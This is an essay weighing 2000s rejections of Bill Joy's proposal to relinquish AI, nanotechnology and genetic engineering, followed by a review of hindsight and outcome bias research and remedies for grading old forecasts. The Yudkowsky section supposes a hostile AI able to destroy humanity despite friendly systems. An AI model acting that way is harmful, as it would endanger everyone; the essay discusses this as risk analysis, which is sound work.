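# Judging the 2000s Dismissals of AI Relinquishment Fairly

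## What did the people who dismissed AI relinquishment in the 2000s claim?

Relinquishment means giving up the development of a technology, by general agreement or by law, because it is too dangerous to have. It goes further than a pause or moratorium, which halts some line of development for a set time or until developers meet a condition. The best-known call to relinquish artificial intelligence (AI) came in April 2000 from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous parts of AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules).

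Walker wrote in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that Joy's essay "ignited worldwide discussion". Over the following ten years, most of the technologists and philosophers who answered in print rejected relinquishment. Some thought it could not work, some thought it would do harm, and several thought both. Now that AI has come a long way and calls to pause or stop it have returned, any judgment of these answers should depend on what each writer claimed, and the claims differ much more than their shared conclusion suggests.

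### Joy's proposal

Joy said he was not a Luddite. He had written the software that grew into Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system, and had helped design three families of microprocessors. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, which Wired magazine printed in 2000, he wrote that his unease began in autumn 1998, when Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, gave him part of a forthcoming book. In the book, people become nearly immortal by merging with their machines. Joy thought Kurzweil was understating the danger. He then read Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist, who expected robots to displace humans much as North American mammals had displaced South American marsupials.

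Until then, Joy had thought machine intelligence was very far off. He had expected Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, to run into physical limits around 2010. Then a physicist friend told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and he concluded that the trend could continue for another 30 years. He estimated that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for an intelligent robot.

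Joy's essay therefore treats AI as part of robotics, the R in what he called GNR (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics). He set the GNR technologies apart from the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the 20th century, chiefly because they can copy themselves: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". They also need no rare materials or large plants, so knowledge alone could enable a small group to use them. And companies were developing them in open competition, whereas governments had built most of the older weapons in their own laboratories. For the size of the risk, Joy relied on estimates from the philosopher John Leslie, who had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

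Joy arrived at relinquishment by rejecting the alternatives. He thought escape into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers would probably follow those who left. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would hunt down runaway replicators, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He also thought nobody could build defences against robots and engineered organisms in time, and that building them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. That left relinquishment as "the only realistic alternative", which to him meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

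Joy did not specify which technologies should be relinquished. He wrote at one point of "certain GNR technologies", but he neither listed them nor gave a test for telling a forbidden line of AI research from a permitted one. His critics had to decide for themselves what he meant, and they mostly took him to mean whole fields.

Joy was more definite about enforcement. Because companies everywhere would be pursuing GNR, and because its commercial and military uses are hard to separate, he thought relinquishment would need a verification regime like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale". Inspectors would have to work in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. Firms would have to accept transparency, presumably in return for new kinds of protection for their intellectual property. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct modeled on the Hippocratic oath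 and would blow the whistle on violators "even at high personal cost". Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom. He also held that the difficulty of verification grows in proportion to the difficulty of distinguishing forbidden activities from legitimate ones.

As evidence that states could relinquish dangerous technologies, he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. He also reported failures, including the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the United Nations never adopted, and the US Senate's then-recent rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. He thought it was not too late to change course, "but we aren't trying yet".

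Joy was still making his case six years later. In a New Scientist interview, *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), he argued that society should restrict access to knowledge and tools that a few malicious people could use to do enormous harm. This is much closer to a policy on terrorism than to a halt in a field of research.

### The replies of 2000 and 2001

Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the Extropy Institute, answered within weeks, on 7 May 2000. The institute was a think tank for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to get beyond the limits of human biology. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", and he put the chances of success for a global version at "practically zero". He argued that the plan needs the whole species to agree, and that the six billion people then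 alive "do not and will not agree" to forgo technologies with massive benefits and military uses. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread even though they were terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that would become a "frightening dystopia" if anyone added coercion. He also claimed that in practice the policy would bring authoritarian control and still fail, but left that argument for a separate essay.

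Only part of More's ethical objection depends on whether relinquishment would work. He conceded that if the policy could drastically cut the odds of extinction without much sacrifice, it would be the rational and moral choice, but he denied both conditions. He argued that partial relinquishment, the only kind he thought anyone would achieve, would raise the danger by "disarming the responsible". It would also deprive billions of people of new medicine that could save them from disease and, he hoped, from ageing. Even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, he wrote, that would not make it the most ethical choice for someone who values the unfettered search for knowledge, and he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". Because that last claim is about what to value, evidence about treaties or inspectors could not refute it.

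Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, put the point about disarming the responsible in numbers. He was an adviser to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, and he spoke in June 2000 to Ubiquity, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. In the passage that circulated, from the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he said that a relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". If it is 99.99 percent effective, he argued, the 0.01 percent who ignore such calls become the group that develops the technology. This claim is conditional, because Merkle described what follows from anything short of full compliance and left his listeners to supply the premise that full compliance is out of reach. His standard is also strict, since a ban that only delayed a technology would count as completely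 ineffective.

Kurzweil's position was more awkward, since it was his book that had alarmed Joy in the first place, and he had spent the year defending Joy against people who thought the dangerous technologies would never arrive. What he rejected was the remedy. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, published on 23 October, gave several grounds:

- Giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations", because in a competitive environment the gains force everyone down the same road.
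- Giving up a whole field is "untenable". Nanotechnology, his example, is simply where miniaturisation leads, and a great many projects with different aims are pushing it along at once.
- Broad abandonment would drive the work underground, beyond ethics and regulation, and hand a monopoly on deadly expertise to people such as terrorists.
- The sick would pay for it. He asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that bioengineered treatments are cancelled because someone might one day misuse the methods.

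Kurzweil accepted a limited form of relinquishment, which he called "fine-grained". He wrote that relinquishment "at the right level" was part of a responsible answer, and that he and Joy differed only over how narrowly to define what should be given up. Nanotechnologists would forgo physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment, as a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute would require, and replicators that carry their own copying instructions. In Merkle's "broadcast architecture", the devices would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server. Regulators would oversee the work, engineers would build technology-specific defences, and police would have computer-assisted surveillance. Kurzweil took encouragement from the example of computer viruses, whose damage he put at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people get from computers and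 networks. All his worked examples of what to give up come from nanotechnology, and he did not say what fine-grained relinquishment of AI would consist of.

People also often credit Kurzweil with the argument from tyranny, and he did make it, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He wrote that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop the advance of these technologies, and that even such a system would probably fail to avert the dangers because underground work would favour destructive uses. More had promised a similar argument five years earlier.

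Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected Joy's conclusion for a nearly opposite reason. *Not By Reason Alone*, his MIT Technology Review column of 1 September 2000, ran under the question of whether to stop computer science research to keep machines from surpassing humanity, with the answer "Absolutely not". Dertouzos thought it arrogant to suppose that people can work out in advance where a technology leads. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and the Arpanet in 1970 to save on buying machines, but both succeeded because they let people share information, which nobody had planned. He argued that fifty years of hindsight had not settled whether cars or nuclear power were good on balance, so nobody could decide beforehand which technologies to forgo.

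Dertouzos also doubted the danger itself. He wrote that faster chips would not become smarter chips, any more than people get brighter by moving their arms faster, and he saw no critical technology on the research horizon that would lead to intelligent machines. He thought it sensible to wait and see whether anything more than imagination supported the fears. He also wrote, in a sentence readers of the debate tend to overlook, that people should stay vigilant, "ready to stop, when danger is imminent". He evidently thought people could stop, but he objected to stopping in 2000 on the strength of a forecast.

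In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange from January 2001, Kurzweil (2001) opened by calling the argument from unforeseeability "irrelevant". He wrote that nobody needs to anticipate every use of a technology to see danger in every college biotechnology laboratory being able to make self-replicating pathogens. Dertouzos replied that there was no basis at that time for asserting that machine intelligence would be achieved, or that it would not, and he accepted Kurzweil's list of safeguards (ethical guidelines, regulatory oversight, immune responses, computer-assisted surveillance) as partial remedies. Both thought Joy was wrong, but they disagreed about whether the danger he described was real.

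Other responses discussed only nanotechnology. John Seely Brown, the director of the Xerox PARC laboratory, and his co-author Paul Duguid argued that nanoscale devices were feasible in theory but that nobody had laid out a detailed route from laboratory simulation to practical systems. The Foresight Institute quoted this passage for its readers. The essay it came from, which also appeared in a 2001 collection, argues for asking better questions before acting, and the quoted passage is about the state of nanotechnology and has no bearing on treaties. Glenn Reynolds, a member of the Foresight Institute's board, suggested in the online magazine IntellectualCapital that the trouble might be too little technology, since dangerous uses may have the advantage in the early days of nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute quoted his piece on its site. By the middle of the decade, the Center for Responsible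 Nanotechnology was describing a position between "resignation" and "relinquishment". In the interview *Revolution in a Box*, its representatives called for developing molecular manufacturing as fast as people could do so safely, because they saw irresponsible development as the only realistic alternative.

### Slowing a technology and halting it

The early replies mostly treat relinquishment as a single act that either succeeds or fails. Writers later in the decade began to ask instead about the speed and order of technological development. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. He allowed that an imperfect ban can be good enough for some things, such as ozone-destroying chemicals,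 but not for self-replicating machines, where a single breach could be fatal. He thought people can instead influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He called the resulting policy differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

Bostrom later called the idea behind this the technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009) he proposed that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is conditional and sets no date, so it is consistent with a delay of a century, though writers sometimes cite it as if it proved restraint futile.

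The most careful treatment of AI came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation devoted to the risks of advanced AI. He circulated a draft dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky 2006). The finished chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2008), appeared in a volume on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, because individual defectors or small groups can defeat it catastrophically. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries of the United Nations, to act in a particular way. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to carry out a specific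 task.

He called unanimous strategies "unworkable", though people still propose them. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes work for those who have decades to build a movement, but warned that history books cover the movements that had an effect and omit the vast majority that did not. He considered local strategies usually the most plausible, because a hundred million dollars, though hard to raise, is still vastly easier to get than a global political change.

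He then applied these classes to technology. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing a dangerous one is "a difficult majoritarian strategy", and halting or relinquishing one "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy". The first two leave room for action. He recommended considering how much latitude people have to speed up or slow down technologies, and asking which ones they would like to see first. He wanted AI with reliably benevolent goals, which he called Friendly AI, to come before nanotechnology, because Friendly AI would help with nanotechnology but not the reverse. He considered anything that increases available computing power a net negative, because it makes AI easier to build without making it easier to build well.

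Yudkowsky did not derive the word "impossible" from politics alone. For AI, he held, the class of strategy that will do depends on a fact about the technology that nobody gets to choose, namely how much damage a single AI can cause:

- If the first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can hold off a few hostile ones, a majoritarian strategy is enough. Laws could oblige researchers to publish their safety strategies, or penalise those whose systems cause harm.
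- If the first AI to pass some threshold can either destroy humanity or protect it, one careful project is enough, provided it gets there first and gets it right on the first try. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence likely and so concentrated on this case.
- If a single AI can destroy humanity in spite of Friendly AIs, and no AI can stop people from building more of them, only unanimity would do, and "in this scenario we are doomed". Anyone who goes on dealing cards from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs.

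He thought the last case unlikely, and was glad of it. Elsewhere in the chapter he compared the gap between people and a hostile AI to the gap between species. He noted that, on this comparison, people's only defence is never to build such an AI, which he called "excellent advice". So he did not think it would be a mistake to forgo such a system, but he thought nobody could get everyone to do so.

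Two years later the Singularity Institute answered Joy by name. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that he had suggested global regulation and restriction. They countered that well-designed AI could help to eradicate diseases and avert nuclear risks, and that these potential benefits, along with the competitive advantages, would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce". For this reason, the institute's main approach had been to promote Friendly AI. They also suspected that AI was primarily a software problem that new insight, rather than Moore's law, would solve. "Difficult to enforce" is a much weaker claim than "impossible", and their list of research worth funding includes methods for international cooperation on AI and for avoiding an arms race that the least careful competitor might win.

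### How much of this was about AI

Joy had proposed relinquishing several technologies together, and most people responded to them as a group. Merkle spoke of "the new technology" in general. Kurzweil based his arguments on biotechnology and nanotechnology, and treated intelligent robots as a danger that would come after both. Reynolds and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology considered only nanotechnology, as did Brown and Duguid in the passage that the Foresight Institute chose. Bostrom wrote about technologies in general.

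Only a few people addressed AI in particular. Dertouzos dismissed the concern because he saw no sign of AI coming. In his Extropy Institute essay, More gave AI a few paragraphs. He ranked runaway AI with nanotechnology as a far greater danger than genetic engineering, and guessed that it had received less attention because AI seemed to recede with every advance. He still judged that "global relinquishment is not an option", and advised people to absorb machine intelligence into their bodies and organisations while preparing defences against rogue systems. The 2008 chapter is about AI throughout, but its sentence on halting is about undesirable technologies in general, and its references don't include Joy's essay. Only the 2010 paper both answers Joy and deals only with AI. Anyone who describes a 2000s consensus against relinquishing AI is therefore applying to AI arguments that people had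 mostly made about self-replicating nanomachines and engineered germs.

### Four kinds of claim

The replies mix a forecast that restraint will not happen, judgments that it cannot succeed and that it would do harm, and advice on where to put effort instead. The table shows who made which of these four claims. A dash means the writer made no such claim in the text concerned.

| Writer | It will not happen | It cannot succeed | It would do harm | Do this instead |
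|---|---|---|---|---|
| More, Extropy Institute, 2000 | Six billion people will not agree | Chances "practically zero" | Disarms the responsible; prolongs disease and ageing | Speed up development in open societies; prepare defences |
| Merkle, Foresight Institute, 2000 | – | Useless below 100 percent | Leaves the technology to those who ignore the ban | – |
| Dertouzos, MIT Technology Review, 2000 | – | Nobody can tell in advance what to give up | – | Wait for evidence; stop if danger is imminent |
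| Kurzweil, 2000 | Economic competition drives development on | Giving up whole fields is "untenable" | Economic suicide; underground work; lost treatments | Fine-grained relinquishment, oversight, defences |
| Bostrom, 2002 | – | No watertight ban on a lucrative technology | – | Change the pace and the order |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | – | Halting "tends to require" the impossible; slowing is difficult | – | Get Friendly AI right first |
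| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | – | A treaty would be "difficult to enforce" | Loses very large benefits | Friendly AI, with some work on cooperation |

These kinds of claims need different evidence. The historical record can directly confirm a forecast, but it gives much weaker support to a claim of impossibility, because people may fail to do things they could have done. Judging a claim of harm requires comparing the world with one that never existed, and the quality of advice depends on the options the adviser had at the time.

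Several of the writers moved from one kind of claim to another without saying so. The clearest case is More, who mainly argued that people will not agree to relinquishment, under a heading to the effect that it cannot work. Kurzweil used his economic point both as a harm that a country would suffer by abstaining and as the reason no country will abstain. Merkle's sentence counts against an actual proposal only if some people will always defect, which is a forecast. Yudkowsky kept the kinds of claim more separate than the others did, but people who repeat his line usually drop the hedge in "tends to require".

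Joy also made confident claims, which can be sorted the same way. He forecast that the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, and that an intelligent robot would be possible by 2030. He judged that shields could not work in the time available, which is as flat a claim of impossibility as any his critics made about treaties. He was more guarded about whether his own proposal was feasible. He wrote in his Wired essay that verification would be "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one", and supported this with the record of arms control on weapons that, he acknowledged, were easier to separate from civilian work.

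## How does knowing the outcome distort the judgment of an old forecast, and what guards against it?

Anyone who grades the replies to Joy today knows that AI became far more capable and that no general halt to its development came about, which the writers did not know. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, when it should be judged by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Hindsight bias matters most for the forecasts in the debate, such as More's that six billion people would not agree to relinquishment, while outcome bias matters most for the advice, such as Yudkowsky's to get Friendly AI built first.

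### Fischhoff's experiments

The standard evidence for hindsight bias comes from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, whose *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975) reported three experiments with Israeli university students.

In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, another a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two described people in psychotherapy. One group read only the passage and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Each of four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented a different one of these outcomes as what had really happened, so three of the groups read a false ending. The false endings are important, since a true ending might look likely simply because the passage contained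 good clues to it.

For the Gurkha war, the average estimates of the English-speaking students were as follows.

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

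The other events showed the same pattern. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than students who had read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand. Very few students called the reported outcome certain. Most thought events could have gone otherwise, but they gave the alternatives too little weight.

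Fischhoff also asked how relevant each fact in the passage was, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Among the Hebrew-speaking students, those who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those who had read no ending. So the ending also changed which facts the students considered important.

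The second experiment tested whether people can set the outcome aside. Fischhoff had eighty students read passages with endings and answer as they would have without knowing what happened. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high on average, statistically indistinguishable from the 10.8 points of the first experiment. In the third experiment, 94 students had to guess how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending put the reported outcome 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. This task closely resembles grading an old forecast, since the grader has to work out how things looked to someone who didn't know the outcome.

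Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own forecasts. Fischhoff described a study he ran with Ruth Beyth in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had occurred, and lower ones to events they believed had not. When veterans of the 2000s debate recall having always thought a treaty was hopeless, or having always seen AI coming, their recollections are weak evidence of what they thought at the time.

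Fischhoff did not object to learning from outcomes. Someone who has seen the weaker side win two of four similar wars may reasonably raise their estimate of the weaker side's chances after it wins a fifth. The mistake is to believe they could have reached the higher estimate before that war. Fischhoff found no way to prove how much revision is justified for a war that happened only once, and relinquishment of AI poses the same difficulty.

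### Replications

Researchers have repeated this work many times, with mixed recent results. They usually report effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found an average effect of 0.39.

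Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants and found the bias again, with an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, publicly registered their plan, then repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no difference between the judgments people made with and without an ending. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The printed interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided and may contain a misprint. If it is right, the result suggests that the effect in that sample was weak rather than absent.

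FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 paper. It records the attempt by Chen and colleagues as successful, and those by Seda and colleagues and by Pinto in 2024 as failed. The two failures may come from a single set of data, because both studies looked for a link between hindsight bias and symptoms of depression and describe the null result in nearly the same words.

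People may also be somewhat better at setting an outcome aside than Fischhoff's second experiment implied. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) had participants judge the same scenarios three times in a row. When participants were told to judge with foresight after being told to judge with hindsight, their estimates came down again.

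*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025) concluded that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real settings. Fischhoff is reviewing a field he founded, but the meta-analysis and the largest direct replication support him on the average effect. The size of the bias is less certain. A grader should expect a moderate distortion that varies with the material and the people, and should check judgments made in hindsight rather than discard them all. Participants who judged the Gurkha war had no reputation at stake in it, whereas many of those who now judge the debate about AI have taken a side. This difference may matter, because *Hindsight Bias* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007) noted that in financial decisions the bias seems to depend on how favourable the outcome is and on people's self-serving strategies.

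### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias affects how probable an outcome seems. A judge who has the probabilities exactly right can still show outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated this effect in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by stating the probabilities outright.

In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things and made the same choice in both cases.

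That experiment had only 20 participants, so its figures are imprecise. But Baron and Hershey found the same tendency in further experiments, including one with monetary gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where hidden skill could not affect the result. People rated a decision to refuse a gamble more highly when they learned that the gamble would have lost. At the end of the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but the bias was still present among those seven.

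Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people. Each participant saw only one version, as a judge in ordinary life would. They found large effects, from 0.77 to 1.1, and an effect of 0.64 even among people who said outcomes should not be considered. The evidence for outcome bias is therefore stronger than the evidence for hindsight bias, although both experiments concern brief medical stories.

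Baron and Hershey accepted a bad result as reasonable but fallible evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, but held that it adds nothing when the judge has all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Most of the replies to Joy are close to the second situation, because the writers published their reasons. The outcome is more useful for judging something like Merkle's short remark to Ubiquity, in which he gives a conclusion and leaves a premise unstated. Even there, it would be better to look for his reasons elsewhere than to infer them from what happened later.

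### Judging negligence before and after an accident

Courts face this problem constantly, because a judge or jury usually considers a precaution only after an accident. Kamin and Rachlinski tested the effect in 1995 with a case based on a real lawsuit, in which a city had decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge where a blockage could cause a flood. They told participants that the city was negligent if the foreseeable probability of flooding was above 10 percent.

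One group had only the information the city had when it made its decision, and 76 percent of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify precautions. A second group had the same information but also knew that a flood had occurred, and 57 percent of them found the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood and was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56 percent of them found the city negligent. Neither the explicit 10 percent standard nor the instruction stopped the outcome from affecting the verdicts.

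These figures come from Yudkowsky (2007), *Hindsight bias*, an essay written between the draft and the publication of his chapter on AI risk. One of the forecasters now being judged had therefore already written about the bias his judges would have. The essay credits the Gurkha experiment to the wrong paper, Fischhoff and Beyth's, as a reader pointed out in the comments. It is mainly about the cost of caution. Engineers had warning signs about the seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but to prevent the disaster without hindsight, they would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious, at far greater expense.

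Likewise, a critic who faults Dertouzos or More for not acting on the warning about AI has to consider the other warnings that seemed as serious in 2000, starting with those in Joy's own essay about self-replicating nanomachines. No one was then proposing to relinquish only AI, an option that stands out now because only AI has since advanced so quickly.

### Two outcomes that favour opposite sides

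The drawbridge case had one outcome, which made the city look bad. The relinquishment debate has at least two, and they distort the judgment in opposite directions.

Knowing that no government or treaty has imposed a general moratorium on AI makes the dismissals look obviously right. More's "practically zero" seems like plain realism, and Joy's hopes for a worldwide inspection regime seem naive. But companies now train the most capable AI systems in a few huge computing clusters, which are much easier to find than a basement laboratory. Knowing this makes the dismissals look careless, since several depended on the idea that small groups would carry on in secret, and Joy's inspectors start to look practical.

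These two distortions do not cancel out, and Fischhoff's results on relevance suggest why. Knowing an outcome makes particular sentences stand out, and these two outcomes draw attention to different sentences. A reader thinking about the missing treaty will notice Joy's report that the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and pass quickly over what he reported about the Chemical Weapons Convention. A reader thinking about the clusters will notice what he wrote about verification, but may not notice that Joy, like his critics, believed that the dangerous technologies would need no large facilities and that knowledge alone would be enough. If the clusters show that his critics were wrong on that point, so was he.

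Hindsight also distorts judgments of Joy's forecasts. He thought molecular assemblers were quite likely within 20 years, and they did not arrive in that time. His date of 2030 for an intelligent robot now looks far less eccentric than it did to Dertouzos. Joy seems like an alarmist or a prophet depending on which forecast a reader remembers, but neither impression shows whether he argued well in April 2000.

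The outcome is also still unsettled. Governments could agree on a moratorium next year, or a new method could make powerful AI cheap to train. Neither event would change what More or Yudkowsky wrote or the evidence they had. If such news would change a grade, the grade was based on the outcome rather than the argument.

### Guards that work better than a warning

The easiest remedy is to warn graders about the bias and ask them to be careful, but this did little for Kamin and Rachlinski's third group. Fischhoff's 2025 review concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, and Blank, Musch and Pohl had earlier reported that the first attempts with warnings had limited success. The better methods change what the grader does or sees. Fischhoff had proposed most of them by 1974, but the evidence for them is uneven.

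**Arguing for the outcome that did not happen.** Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, advised people to use what they know about a past situation to construct other ways it could have developed, and then to judge how convincing those are. If the alternatives seem absurd after an honest attempt, there is more reason to think the actual outcome was close to inevitable. If they seem reasonable, the grader should lower their estimate of how inevitable it was. Blank, Musch and Pohl report that instructions to reason about alternatives have sometimes reduced the bias more than warnings have, though reducing it substantially typically takes a great deal of work.

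For relinquishment, a grader needs two such exercises because there are two outcomes. The first is to write the most plausible history in which states agreed by 2015 to restrict some kinds of AI research, using only precedents known in the 2000s. The second is to write a history in which powerful AI came from a clever idea and ran on ordinary computers, as Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute half expected in 2010. A grader who does only the first will correct the bias in favour of the dismissers but not the bias against them.

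**Working from dated documents.** Fischhoff also suggested looking for the original uncertainty in records that people made before they knew the result, such as transcripts of what reached the American admiral at Pearl Harbor before the attack, or diaries showing how Stalin or Chamberlain saw Hitler in 1939. He thought such records were rare, but they are plentiful for the relinquishment debate, which took place in print. The cut-off date for evidence has to be different for each writer, however. More's reply is from May 2000, so nothing from 2006 can count against it, while the Singularity Institute had ten more years of evidence for its 2010 paper.

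Documents do not fully remove the bias, because a grader who knows the outcome also chooses which documents to look for. A search for early papers that predicted the importance of huge computers will find some and miss the larger number that predicted something else. One remedy is for graders to write down what they expect to find before they look. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) recommends that historians do this, and calls it retrodiction, meaning the prediction of what unseen evidence about the past will show. A historian might state a prediction and a level of confidence before an archive releases its files, and later publish the result. In one of the paper's examples, a historian had concluded that Britain's war debts to the United States were effectively laid to rest in 1940, but later archival work showed that they kept causing diplomatic tension for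 decades.

Gill and colleagues argue for the method but do not measure whether it reduces the bias. In a related test, *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) surveyed 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. According to Rubin's summary in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, those who had registered their predictions in advance found their results neither more nor less expected in retrospect than those who had not (a correlation of −0.01). Writing a prediction down may therefore do little to change how obvious the answer feels afterwards, but it leaves a record that other people can compare with the answer, which is the more useful benefit.

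One guard is to hide the outcome from the graders. Fischhoff's 1974 example was Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer and model prisoner who fled that spring while on an overnight pass from the Oregon State Penitentiary. A newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed he could not be trusted. Fischhoff proposed sending the disguised file to other prison wardens and asking whether they would have issued the pass. If they would have, Cupp, the Oregon warden, deserved more sympathy.

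Fischhoff's data support this method better than any other. In his third experiment, students who had not read an ending accurately guessed how other students without an ending had answered. Their guesses were, on average, within 3.5 points of the answers in the first experiment. Instructing students to ignore an ending they had read did not achieve this accuracy.

It is hard to find a grader today who doesn't know what happened to AI, but removing the subject from an argument partly makes up for this. A grader can judge whether "a ban on technology X is useless" follows from "a ban on technology X will be imperfect" without knowing what X is. This works for an argument's logic but much less well for its factual premises, because a grader who has to ask whether X needs large facilities will soon guess what it is. Criticism from the writers' contemporaries can also help. When Kurzweil told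 Dertouzos in 2001 that the unforeseeability of technology was irrelevant to the danger of engineered pathogens, he had his own position to defend, but he didn't know how things would turn out.

**Discounting.** Where none of this is possible, Fischhoff suggested lowering the apparent likelihood of whatever happened, as a crude correction, on the assumption that we know less than we feel we do. The 10.8 points from his first experiment give some idea of how much to lower it, but only for short passages about unfamiliar events. There is no good reason to expect the same figure for a technology that graders read about every day.

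### Jervis on Iraq

In 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme, and official inquiries looked for the blunders that had caused the error. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis objected that the inquiries had largely assumed, rather than shown, that a wrong answer must come from bad reasoning.

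Jervis asked what careful analysts should have concluded from the information they had, and compared the analysts' actual conclusion with the alternatives open to them at the time. Saddam Hussein had possessed weapons of mass destruction, had used chemical weapons, and had deceived inspectors in the 1990s. The hypothesis that he had since got rid of his weapons, yet was obstructing inspections despite the great harm this did him, would have looked less plausible than the analysts' conclusion that he still had them. Jervis therefore judged their conclusion reasonable, though false.

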